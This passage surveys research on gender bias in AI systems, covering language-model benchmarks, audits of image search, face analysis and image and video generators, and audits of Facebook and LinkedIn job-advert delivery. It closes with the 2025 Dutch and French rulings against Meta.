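Merzlyakova and colleagues gave three small models 360 of these questions as multiple choice, as statements to rate on an agreement scale, and as open questions. On the maths question, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in multiple choice but wrote "The boy" in free text. Llama 3.1 8B chose "the girl" in multiple choice but wrote "Neither of them" in free text. Across all the questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Even reordering the options sometimes changed the apparent direction of a model's bias.

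Free text scores lower partly because it lets a model avoid the question, so a low score may reflect avoidance rather than fairness. The agreement scales had a different flaw, which was that models gave strong answers in both directions and these averaged out to near zero. Larger models may be more consistent, but a single format is not a sound basis for ranking companies.

Letting models decline to answer can matter even when the question format stays the same. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to guess patients' gender from 958 French hospital records with the gendered wording removed. The two Qwen2.5 models mostly chose the "uncertain" option, while Llama 3.1 8B confidently guessed "male", although 48% of the patients were women.

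The test sentences can be faulty. When Murillo and colleagues adapted WinoMT, they had to correct grammatical errors, logical failures and unnatural phrasing, problems that Blodgett and colleagues had identified in 2021. *WinoPron* (2024) points out that Winogender treats "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable, although systems handle some forms less accurately than others, so a system's difficulty with a grammatical form can be mistaken for bias.

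WinoBias also treats an occupation as stereotypically female if women hold more than half of the jobs. Women were 61% of accountants, so a sentence with a male accountant counts as going against the stereotype, although many people would picture an accountant as a man. If a system has learned the popular image and not the statistics, as Farkas and Németh's results suggest, WinoBias will count some of the system's stereotyped answers as unstereotyped and understate the bias.

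### From test sentences to ordinary text

Benchmark sentences deliberately leave out the clues that ordinary writing provides. Zhao and colleagues checked how much this matters by swapping the genders in a standard collection of ordinary texts. The neural system that had done badly on WinoBias scored 66.4 on the original texts and 65.9 on the swapped ones. A large gap on WinoBias is therefore evidence of what a system relies on when it has few other clues, but it doesn't measure how often the system makes mistakes. Sentences with few clues do occur in practice, as in the example of the Turkish doctor.

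*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) used texts closer to everyday writing. The researchers paid 100 people to write 640 short texts, including messages to friends and complaints about neighbours. In April 2025, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite the texts as journalism or as comedy. When a text already contained "he" or "she", the models got the main person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time, even when the person's job was unstereotypical for their gender. This is far better than the 2019 translation systems did on WinoMT, although rewriting in English is an easier task.

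When the text gave no gender, the models often added the stereotypical one, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) also found that GPT-4o strongly tended to write "she" in traditionally feminine contexts. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models in *ProText* more often chose "he". They also inferred a person's gender from their partner's. In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o's version made Eli a woman waiting for "her husband".

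Kotek and colleagues count as errors some changes that would bother few readers, such as replacing "they" with "she" for a Mrs Thompson. The invented pronouns matter more, because someone who asks for a livelier version of a note about a doctor may get one with an unrequested "he" and send it without noticing.

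## Audits of image search, face analysis and image generators

Gender is easy to count in pictures. A sentence can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, but viewers nearly always take a doctor in a photograph for a man or a woman. Researchers were auditing image search engines years before image generators existed, and the method has changed little since.

### How an image audit works

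Researchers choose a list of occupations or roles, collect pictures for each, label the apparent gender of the people shown, and compare the shares with a baseline. Kay, Matuszek and Munson applied this method to Google's image search in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They matched 96 occupations in US labour statistics to search terms and downloaded the top 100 pictures for each in July 2013. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each picture, and the researchers used the majority label.

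Gender is hard to label in some image search results. Kay and colleagues dropped firefighters because so many of the pictures were dark silhouettes in uniform, and hairdressers because so many also showed a client. If they had asked the workers labelling the images to pick out the hairdresser, a worker who assumes that hairdressers are women would have picked the woman, and the audit would have measured that worker's stereotype instead of Google's results. The final audit covered 45 occupations.

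Newer audits often use software to label the images. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the 2026 audit of four Stable Diffusion versions, used the face-analysis program DeepFace to label 8,000 images. One author checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48. Errors at that rate could not produce a result such as 97% men, but they matter when the result is close to 50%.

Whether an image generator appears biased can depend on the baseline. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed women in 55 of 100 pictures of teachers, which is within the margin of error of an equal split. But women are 74% of American teachers, and the pictures showed about a quarter fewer women than they would have if they matched that share.

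### Google's image search

Kay and colleagues compared image search results with the workforce and found that women were slightly underrepresented. In an occupation where women hold half the jobs, they would be about 45% of the people in the search results. The results also seemed to exaggerate the share of whichever gender was the majority in an occupation, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). The two distortions add up in jobs that mostly men do, so the pictures showed a larger share of men than the workforce has, but they roughly cancel out in jobs that mostly women do.

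Kay and colleagues also had raters judge the top pictures on adjectives such as "professional", "competent" and "inappropriate". They rated people whose gender matched the majority in their occupation as more professional, competent and trustworthy. The researchers called one version of this the "sexy construction worker problem", because the women in the construction pictures tended to be sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction. Some of the difference may come from the raters, who could have found an ordinary female builder unprofessional.

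Users seem to prefer stereotyped results. Participants asked to pick a picture of an occupation for a business presentation tended to choose someone of the expected gender, and they rated pages of results higher when they matched the stereotype. A search engine that gave people what they preferred would therefore preserve the stereotype.

In their last study, Kay and colleagues tested whether search results affect what people believe about the workforce. Participants first estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. They were fairly accurate, and the real figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in their answers. Two weeks later, they saw a page of results in which the researchers had changed the mix of women and men, and estimated again. On average, the page determined about 7% of the new estimate, so replacing a page of only men with a page of only women would raise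 someone's estimate by about seven percentage points. This effect is small, and it was measured immediately after participants saw the page. Kay and colleagues suggest, by analogy with research on television, that years of such pages might have a larger effect, but they did not test this.

Munson and his colleagues did not recommend a particular baseline for search engines. A company could leave the exaggeration in its results, match the proportions of men and women in the workforce, or show equal numbers of each. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson said that designers might reach different conclusions but should at least make the choice consciously.

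### Pictures and text

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues used the same method on a much larger scale. In August 2020 they searched Google Images for 3,495 occupations and social roles, from "physicist" to "neighbour", and collected the top 100 pictures for each. They hired 6,392 people to label the faces. A role's score is the share of men minus the share of women, so −1 means all women, 0 means equal numbers and 1 means all men.

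For comparison, they scored the same roles in text by measuring how close each one was to male and female words in a word embedding trained on Google News. The pictures averaged 0.14, which corresponds to 57% men, and the text averaged 0.03. Gender associations were stronger in the pictures than in the text, both for roles linked to men and for roles linked to women.

The text and picture scores are not quite comparable. Guilbeault and colleagues stretched the text scale so that the most feminine role scored −1 and the most masculine scored 1, whereas a picture score of −1 requires 100% women. They report that other ways of scaling gave the same result. The comparison with the workforce is easier to interpret. Across 685 occupations, the census figures averaged 0.08 and the pictures 0.15, or about 54% and 57.5% men, so Google's pictures overrepresented men by an average of only 3.5 percentage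 points. The pictures were closer to public opinion, scoring only 0.025 more male than the ratings from 2,500 people of which gender they expected in each role. Farkas and Németh had found the same pattern in Google's Hungarian translations.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 423 Americans. Each participant looked up 22 occupations on Google and uploaded either a picture or a written description from Google News. After each upload, they rated which gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 to 1. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and rated the occupations on the same scale.

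The uploaded pictures were far more gendered than the descriptions, many of which mentioned no gender. Annotators checked each upload for a man or a woman, so this result did not depend on word embeddings. People who had searched for pictures then gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral than those of the other two groups. Reading descriptions made no measurable difference. The gap was much wider for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures.

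An average shift of 0.06 is modest. The study shows that pictures strengthen associations, at least for a few minutes, but it doesn't show that anyone treated a woman differently as a result. Participants also took an Implicit Association Test on men and science. Those who had searched for pictures showed more bias than the control group, even three days later, but not significantly more than those who had searched for text. Guilbeault and colleagues call that result suggestive.

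### Young women and older men

Search results with equal numbers of men and women could still suggest a hierarchy. If a search for "surgeon" returned five men in their fifties and five women in their twenties, most viewers would guess that the men were in charge.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women appear younger than men in pictures across the internet. Labellers judged the women in Google pictures to be younger than the men. Stereotypes may have influenced those guesses, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose true ages are known. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in those from Google and 3.27 years younger in those from Wikipedia.

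The baseline for age is less controversial than the one for counts. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. In service and production jobs, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, yet in Google's images the men looked older.

The age gap correlates only very weakly with an occupation's status (0.08) and median earnings (0.11), each of which accounts for about 1% of the variation or less. This is weak support for the claim in the paper's summary that the gap is starkest in occupations with higher status and earnings, which would be direct evidence of a hierarchy. The age gap itself is much better evidence, because it appears in nearly every kind of picture the researchers examined.

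The link between gender and age also appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, roles that seemed more male also seemed older, with a correlation of 0.87. Roles such as "intern" were at the young, female end and "director of research" at the old, male end.

In an experiment with 459 Americans, people who had just uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so this difference partly reflects what they already believed. The control group, who saw no pictures of workers, also guessed lower ages for occupations they thought of as female, by 2.15 years. Searching for pictures of workers widened this gap by roughly 0.84 years, which is a fairer estimate of the effect. Control participants also recommended hiring younger people for occupations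 they associated with women, which shows an existing preference rather than an effect of Google.

In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names chosen to be similar in popularity and apparent age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

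The same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores slightly more than women's, by 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over thirty years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not score men higher at every age. The scores also don't isolate the effect of gender, because the model had written different résumés for women and men. The invented careers are more worrying, because a woman who asks for a draft résumé may well not notice that the model has made her more junior than it would have made a man.

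### Sorting faces into two genders

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women went above 30% (Balestrio, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). An average over all women, or over all darker-skinned people, would have partly hidden how high those rates were.

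A 2019 follow-up found that the companies named in the audit had responded by updating their programs and had substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, so the 2018 figures no longer describe those products. That same year, the US standards agency NIST reported on face recognition, a different task in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false match rates differed between demographic groups by factors of ten or more.

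*Newer Is Not Fairer* relied on such software, using DeepFace to label the people in its images, and checked 50of the labels. DeepFace classified only 9.7% of the people as Black, so a random sample of 50 would include about five people classified as Black, too few to show whether the program still makes more mistakes about Black women.

In 2018 Os Keyes, who later co-wrote *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* with Creel, objected to using programs to infer gender from faces at all, however accurate they are. Such a program overrides what people say about their own gender. Keyes warned that someone could use one to police access to public toilets, possibly with violence. In Keyes's view, more varied training data would not help, because no system that assigns people a gender without their consent can be inclusive of trans people.

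Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, accept the objection but defend some audits. They use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which ranks men and masculinity above women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who do not fit the two categories. They argue that labelling faces by gender always contributes to oppositional sexism but can still measure traditional sexism correctly, because traditional sexism often depends on how other people see someone. For example, a man who harasses women in the street acts on how he perceives their gender, without asking how they identify. Dong and Wang conclude that researchers should use such labels only when they have no reasonable alternative, and should claim to have measured only perceived gender in a particular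 setting.

This seems a sensible rule for auditing image generators, since nobody in a generated picture has an identity to get wrong. But the labels still reinforce the idea that every face is male or female, and they limit what the audits can find. Kay and colleagues used two categories because the labour statistics do. Guilbeault's labellers chose "non-binary" 2% of the time, and the researchers left those labels out of the main analysis. These audits therefore provide almost no evidence about how the internet portrays non-binary people.

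### Image generators and occupations

The first large audits of image generators appeared in 2023. Luccioni and colleagues tested 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators and found that the images showed mostly white men. Bloomberg also published an audit that year.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* shows that the bias in Stable Diffusion went beyond stereotyping. The paper covers ten occupations historically held by men and ten historically held by women, and women's share of the real jobs averages about half across all twenty. A generator that matched the workforce would have shown about 50% men, but the four Stable Diffusion versions averaged 76.4%. Even in the ten occupations historically held by women, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women are 82% of American social workers but were 22% of those in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. Stereotyping social workers as women would have produced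 a higher share, so these versions seem to have treated men as the default for almost any job.

The share of men among the people depicted did not fall steadily from version to version. It was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. The newest version had the lowest share of men overall but the highest among pilots, at 98%.

The newer commercial generators that Contreras tested in 2025 did show women in jobs that women mostly do. Midjourney behaved similarly in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), which generated pictures for 67 occupations without specifying a gender. When the prompt named the occupation, 82.1% of the pictures showed men, and women appeared for only eleven occupations. Labour statistics were available for eight of those eleven, and women were the majority in seven. When the prompt described the work instead, the share of men fell to 65.7%. Each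 figure is based on one picture per occupation, so it is only a rough guide, but the gap suggests that some of the bias is tied to job titles.

### A person

Requests that mention no job avoid most of the argument about which baseline to use, since about half of all people are women. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* took this approach with Google image searches for "person" in 37 countries. The word also has the advantage of a single form, even in languages such as Spanish, where "la persona" can be a man or a woman.

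In January 2026, Balestrio tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each generator produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts, and Balestrio used DeepFace to estimate the gender and age of the people shown.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, men | GPT Image 1.5, average age | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, men | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, average age |
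|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 33.7 | 13.5% | 24.1 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 31.2 | 1.0% | 28.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 32.9 | 10.2% | 25.3 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 29.0 | 0.5% | 28.5 |

Overall, OpenAI's model showed 70.6% men and Google's 93.7% women. DeepFace classified about 96% of the people from each model as white.

GPT Image 1.5's output for the prompt "a human being" closely resembles the knower Adam criticised, who was supposed to be anybody but was a particular kind of man. Google's model produced nearly the opposite for the same prompt. This difference between two companies' systems supports Adam's claim that the builders matter, but it does not show that either company intended its result. Companies do adjust what their generators show, and can misjudge the adjustment, as Google did before it withdrew Gemini's images of people in 2024.

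In OpenAI's pictures, the prompts that produced more women also produced younger people, as Guilbeault's findings would predict, but in Google's pictures, the prompts that produced more women produced slightly older people. The people in Google's pictures were still about five years younger on average than those in OpenAI's, but the two models differ in so many ways that their gender mix may not be the reason.

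### When the numbers are equal

An audit can also fix the number of women in advance and examine how the generator portrays them. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied attractiveness this way in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, testing 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Most of their prompts asked for a woman or a man in one of eight occupations, and none mentioned looks.

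In a sample that 550 Americans rated for attractiveness from 1 to 7, photographs of real people averaged 3.10. Pictures from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher. Two rating programs scored 37% of the women generated on request, and 23% of all generated faces, as more attractive than the median professional fashion model.

The evidence is mixed on whether generators idealise women more than men, although those two figures suggest they do. Human raters found both the generated women and the generated men better-looking than real people. One rating program scored the men slightly higher than the women, while another scored the women higher by almost a standard deviation. The programs' results were much more consistent on race, with all of them ranking faces from prompts for Nigerians last. Looking attractive can also be an advantage,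 since people tend to judge attractive faces more competent. But attractive generated faces may put real people at a disadvantage. In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, participants who had seen especially attractive generated faces later advanced fewer real candidates to an interview.

Expression and posture bear more directly on status. The 2024 audit *Smiling Women Pitching Down* found that generated pictures tended to show women smiling and with their heads lowered. Both can make someone look friendly and deferential, which fits the belief that men take charge and women attend to others. But women may also smile more than men in real photographs, so the generators could be copying a difference without enlarging it.

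### Video

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, adapted the word association test to video. They generated 30 five-second clips for each of 17 occupations with the original version of OpenAI's Sora, and measured whether the clips were closer to clips of men or of women. The scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the real share of men in each occupation. As with word embeddings, a high correlation does not rule out exaggeration. For three occupations, including doctor, people who watched the clips judged that more than 27 of the 30 showed men, although far fewer than 90% of doctors are male. Counting the men was a better measure than the automatic score, which was only small to medium for these occupations, apparently because it also picked up their work clothes.

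Sun and colleagues also tested seven prizes. Sora associated all the scientific ones with men and the Nobel Peace Prize very slightly with women, which broadly matches who has won them. It also associated women with pleasant things much more strongly than it did men (an effect size of 1.07). Together, these results resemble the stereotype that women are nicer and men achieve more.

Users can override these defaults by stating a gender in the prompt. *FAIRT2V* (2026) tested this for four occupations, and the generated videos consistently showed the stated gender. The bias matters most when users ask for "a doctor" without specifying gender and accept the result.

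Sora's clips mostly showed a face against a grey background, so viewers couldn't tell who was giving orders. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) examined fuller scenes from two newer models, Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, and found bias in the dialogue and sound as well as the images. Its three video cases concerned age, disability and class. Researchers could use the same approach to check whether women in generated office scenes run the meeting or take notes.

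## Audits of job advertising and recommendation systems

Adverts are harder to check for gender bias than image search results. Anyone can search for images of "surgeon" and count the women, but each person sees only the adverts selected for them. This matters especially for job adverts, because a woman who never hears of a vacancy can't apply for it.

### How an advert reaches a person

An advertiser begins by choosing an audience, such as all adults in one state, and a budget. The platform then picks the people in that audience who will see the advert. Each time somebody opens a page with room for an advert, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. As Ali, Korolova and colleagues explain in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Facebook combined the bid with estimates of how people would respond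 to the advert and how relevant a particular user would find it. In simplified form:

score = bid per click × predicted chance of a click.

Suppose a jobs website bids 20 cents per click, and the platform predicts that 0.15% of both women and men who see its advert will click. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.03 cents per showing. A shoe shop with the same predicted click rate bids 30 cents, but only for women, so its score is 0.045 cents. If no other advertiser takes part, the shop wins every auction for a woman and the jobs advert goes only to men, even though the website asked for both sexes and the shop had no interest in who saw the jobs.

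Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four sources of a gender gap in who sees a job advert. The advertiser may target men. The platform's predictions may favour men. The advertiser may ask for as many clicks or applications as possible, rather than as many viewers, and one sex may be more likely to respond. More men may be online that day, or rival advertisers may bid more for women. In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by gender. That removed the most obvious source but not the other three.

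### A thousand simulated job seekers

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) carried out an early audit of Google, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, using a program they wrote to run many web browsers at once, each behaving like a separate user. In May 2014 they created 1,000 simulated users and set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for half and male for the other half. Each simulated user visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected the adverts that Google placed on the *Times of India* site.

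The clearest difference was in adverts for a coaching service for executives seeking jobs that paid over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female users. The program assigned the genders at random and the users otherwise behaved identically, so the gender setting must have caused the difference.

The result was fragile, however. Datta and colleagues' four other experiments on gender were inconclusive, and when they repeated this one in July, the coaching adverts had almost disappeared. Google showed them only 48 times, too few for a significant result, though always to male users. One company's campaign therefore accounted for most of the finding.

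Datta and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for the coaching service's ads being shown more often to men. The service may have asked Google to target men, which Google's policies allowed. Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers may have outbid the service for ad space shown to women.

### The price of women's attention

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, looked for the cause. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and ran its advert on Facebook in 191 countries. The advert offered "Information about STEM careers" to women and men over 18, and the website initially bid at most 20 cents per click.

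| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Extra showings to men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

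Facebook showed the advert to men about 28% more often than to women. The relative gap was widest among people in the middle of their working lives and narrowest among the youngest adults.

Several explanations for the gap failed. Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so Facebook had no apparent reason to show it to fewer of them. Women also made up 54% of American Facebook users and were more active on the site than men. Lambrecht and Tucker then tested whether Facebook's software had picked up local prejudice, and found that the gap was not significantly wider in countries where fewer women worked or went to school. This test was rather weak, because the World Bank figures they used were missing for many countries. An index of legal and institutional equality covered only 42 countries, and they counted the rest as not above the median.

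They concluded that women saw the advert less often because they were more expensive to reach. Facebook's suggested bids were higher on average for women than for men, and the difference was especially large in the age group where women's showings fell furthest behind men's. Women control much of household spending, and in an online retailer's data, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men who clicked to buy something. Shops therefore have good reason to pay more to reach women, and an advertiser who sets one maximum bid for everybody loses more of the auctions for women.

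This account can still hold even though the website paid an average of 12.1 cents per click for both women and men. The average leaves out auctions that the website lost, because a losing bid costs nothing. Women also clicked more often, so the same price per click implies a higher price per showing. At the average click rates in the paper (0.167% for women and 0.131% for men), a thousand showings cost about 20 cents for women and 16 cents for men.

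Men also saw more of the adverts when Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the campaign on Google, Instagram and Twitter, the three other platforms named in the Technology Policy Institute's *Algorithms overview presentation Fall 2017* (2017). Google showed the advert about 38,000 times to men and 29,000 times to women, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the problem would affect any kind of advert, including those for housing, insurance and jobs in banking.

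The click rates don't entirely rule out biased predictions. Facebook tries to show adverts to people who will respond. If its software underestimated most women's interest in STEM, it might have shown this advert only to the few who seemed keenest, and those women would click a lot.

The practical loss was also smaller than the number of showings suggests. The figures for all ages add up to 3,507 clicks from women and 3,570 from men, so the website received almost as many visits from women. If women had seen the advert as often as men and kept clicking at the same rate, they would have clicked about 970 more times, spread over 191 countries.

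### No sexist builder required

Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation matters for Adam's argument because it doesn't require anyone to have thought that science was for men, or the system to have learned from sexist text or old hiring records. The people running the website wanted to reach both sexes, the shops wanted customers, and Facebook's programmers had built a system that found advertisers cheap clicks. Adam's claim that the builders' outlook enters the system explains little here, but her claim that the harm falls on people lower in the hierarchy could still be true.

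Adam examined Cyc by reading its design, a method that would probably have missed this problem. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that anyone inspecting the advertising code would have found instructions to keep costs down. The problem came from combining those instructions with what other companies were willing to pay.

Gender still affects the outcome through the price of adverts. If it costs more to advertise to women because they do more of the household's shopping, then the division of work at home affects who hears about jobs. People at Facebook also chose to sell job adverts through the same auction as adverts for shoes.

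Advertisers can't easily correct the gap either. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for women and men, so that they could pay more to reach women. Facebook automatically rejected the attempt, because US law forbids targeting a job advert at one sex.

### The same audience, a different advert

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to separate the effect of price from that of the platform's predictions. To test price, they targeted the same advert at the same audience on daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it on the lowest budgets and under 45% on the highest. Since only the budget changed, this is better evidence for Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation than their own study is.

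The researchers then varied the advert while keeping the budget, target audience and timing the same, so that every advert faced the same competition. The people reached were more than 75% men for a bodybuilding advert and more than 90% women for a cosmetics advert, a difference due mostly to the adverts' pictures.

Facebook's response to the first users' clicks does not seem to explain the gap, which was there from the start. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often women or men clicked.

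Ali and colleagues ran Facebook adverts with five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, all made 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. When the target audience was all American adults, men made up about 58% of the people who were shown the masculine pictures and about 44% of those shown the feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and used the result to choose the audience.

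Finally, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and linked the adverts to real vacancies. The audience was 90% men for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs and over 65% women for janitor jobs.

Ali and colleagues say that these figures describe only their own adverts, and that another employer's advert for lumberjacks might reach different people. They also do not call every such gap wrong. Few people would object, for example, if more women than men saw an advert for lipstick.

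### Two jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could defend the lumberjack result by saying that more men are qualified for the job. American law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires. Imana and colleagues therefore compared pairs of similar jobs at companies with different shares of women. Domino's and Instacart, for example, both need people who can drive and deliver food, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform shows the Instacart advert to a larger share of women than the Domino's advert, it can't justify the difference by qualifications.

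The other pairs of adverts were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with both adverts running at once for the same audience. Comparing paired adverts also avoids most of the dispute over baselines, because people only have to decide whether the share of women among viewers should differ between two such similar jobs, not what that share should be.

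To decide whether a difference could be chance, they calculated

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are women's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the audiences, and p is women's share of both together. They counted a gap as significant if Z was above 1.96.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap, and each time the advert from the company or industry with more women reached a larger share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant gap, and the ninth was only just over the threshold for significance. Selling job adverts therefore does not inevitably produce the result found on Facebook.

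The evidence that LinkedIn treats the sexes equally is weaker than the evidence that Facebook treats them differently, because the LinkedIn audiences were small. In one run, women were 54.5% of the people known to have seen the Instacart advert and 49.2% of those known to have seen the Domino's one. The gap of about five percentage points is in the expected direction, but with only 900 people in total, Z is about 1.6. LinkedIn could have a modest bias that this audit was too small to detect.

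Imana and colleagues had asked both platforms to show the adverts to people likely to respond. They then ran the Facebook adverts again, asking for as many viewers as possible. The gaps shrank but were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each kind of job. An advertiser's choice of goal can therefore widen the gap on Facebook, but it doesn't explain all of it.

The paired design controls for ability better than for interest. If more women than men would like to drive for Instacart, Facebook's predictions may have been accurate. But a company's past recruitment may be one reason few women want to work there.

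### What outsiders cannot see

All these researchers worked from outside the platforms. Those who bought adverts saw the same reports as any other customer, which gave totals for groups of users. They didn't see rivals' bids, the platform's prediction for any individual, or which people in the audience were online.

A viewer's gender could be hard to establish. LinkedIn reported where viewers lived but not their gender, so Imana and colleagues used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, which let them infer gender from county. But LinkedIn hid the figures for counties with very few viewers, which excluded between 31% and 44% of the people who saw the adverts in the runs the paper breaks down. Facebook did report gender, but Ali and colleagues could compare only women and men, so their audit did not cover non-binary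 users.

The larger gap in the evidence is that researchers could see who received the adverts they had paid for, but not who received those placed by real employers. They also didn't follow anyone from an advert to an application or a job. The audits show unequal access to information about vacancies, which is close to allocative harm, but they can't show how many women lost work because of it.

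Users know even less. Ali and colleagues compare Facebook with a newspaper, where a woman can turn to a page of jobs that the advertisers expected men to read. Facebook has no such page, so if its software has classed her as uninterested in working at a lumber yard, she won't see the yard's advert or know that it exists.

### The Dutch and French rulings

Regulators, unlike researchers, can demand answers from a company. The campaign group Global Witness ran its own job adverts on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The tests led to four complaints from women's rights groups in the Netherlands and France.

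On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the ruling as Opinion 2025-17. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. It doesn't require intent, so the concept can apply to automated advertising, where a gap can arise unintentionally.

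Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. The institute also found that Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Expecting Meta to show this is a sensible way to deal with the limits of outside audits, because Meta, unlike the complainants, has the records that could settle the matter.

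On 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender and that this amounted to indirect discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Global Witness had brought the case with two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done.

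On 4 November 2025, a Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed with the French decision and was "assessing our options" (Reuters, via LexisNexis). Both rulings concern how Facebook distributes adverts within the audience an advertiser has chosen, so Meta could not comply with them just by restricting which audiences advertisers can choose.

### Recommendations and feedback

Job boards also recommend vacancies, and content-based recommenders do this by matching details in a person's profile with details of a job. If gender is one of those details, a woman and a man with the same qualifications can get different lists. Zhang and Kuhn found this kind of gender bias on Chinese job boards in 2024, according to *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), a study of language models that screen applicants. Unlike Lambrecht and Tucker's result, this one fits Adam's claim about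 builders quite well, because somebody decided that the program should use gender.

Deleting gender from the profiles might not solve the problem. Another common method, collaborative filtering, recommends what similar users chose. If women on a site have mostly applied for office jobs, the program may recommend office jobs to a new user whose early clicks resemble theirs, even if it has no record of the user's gender.

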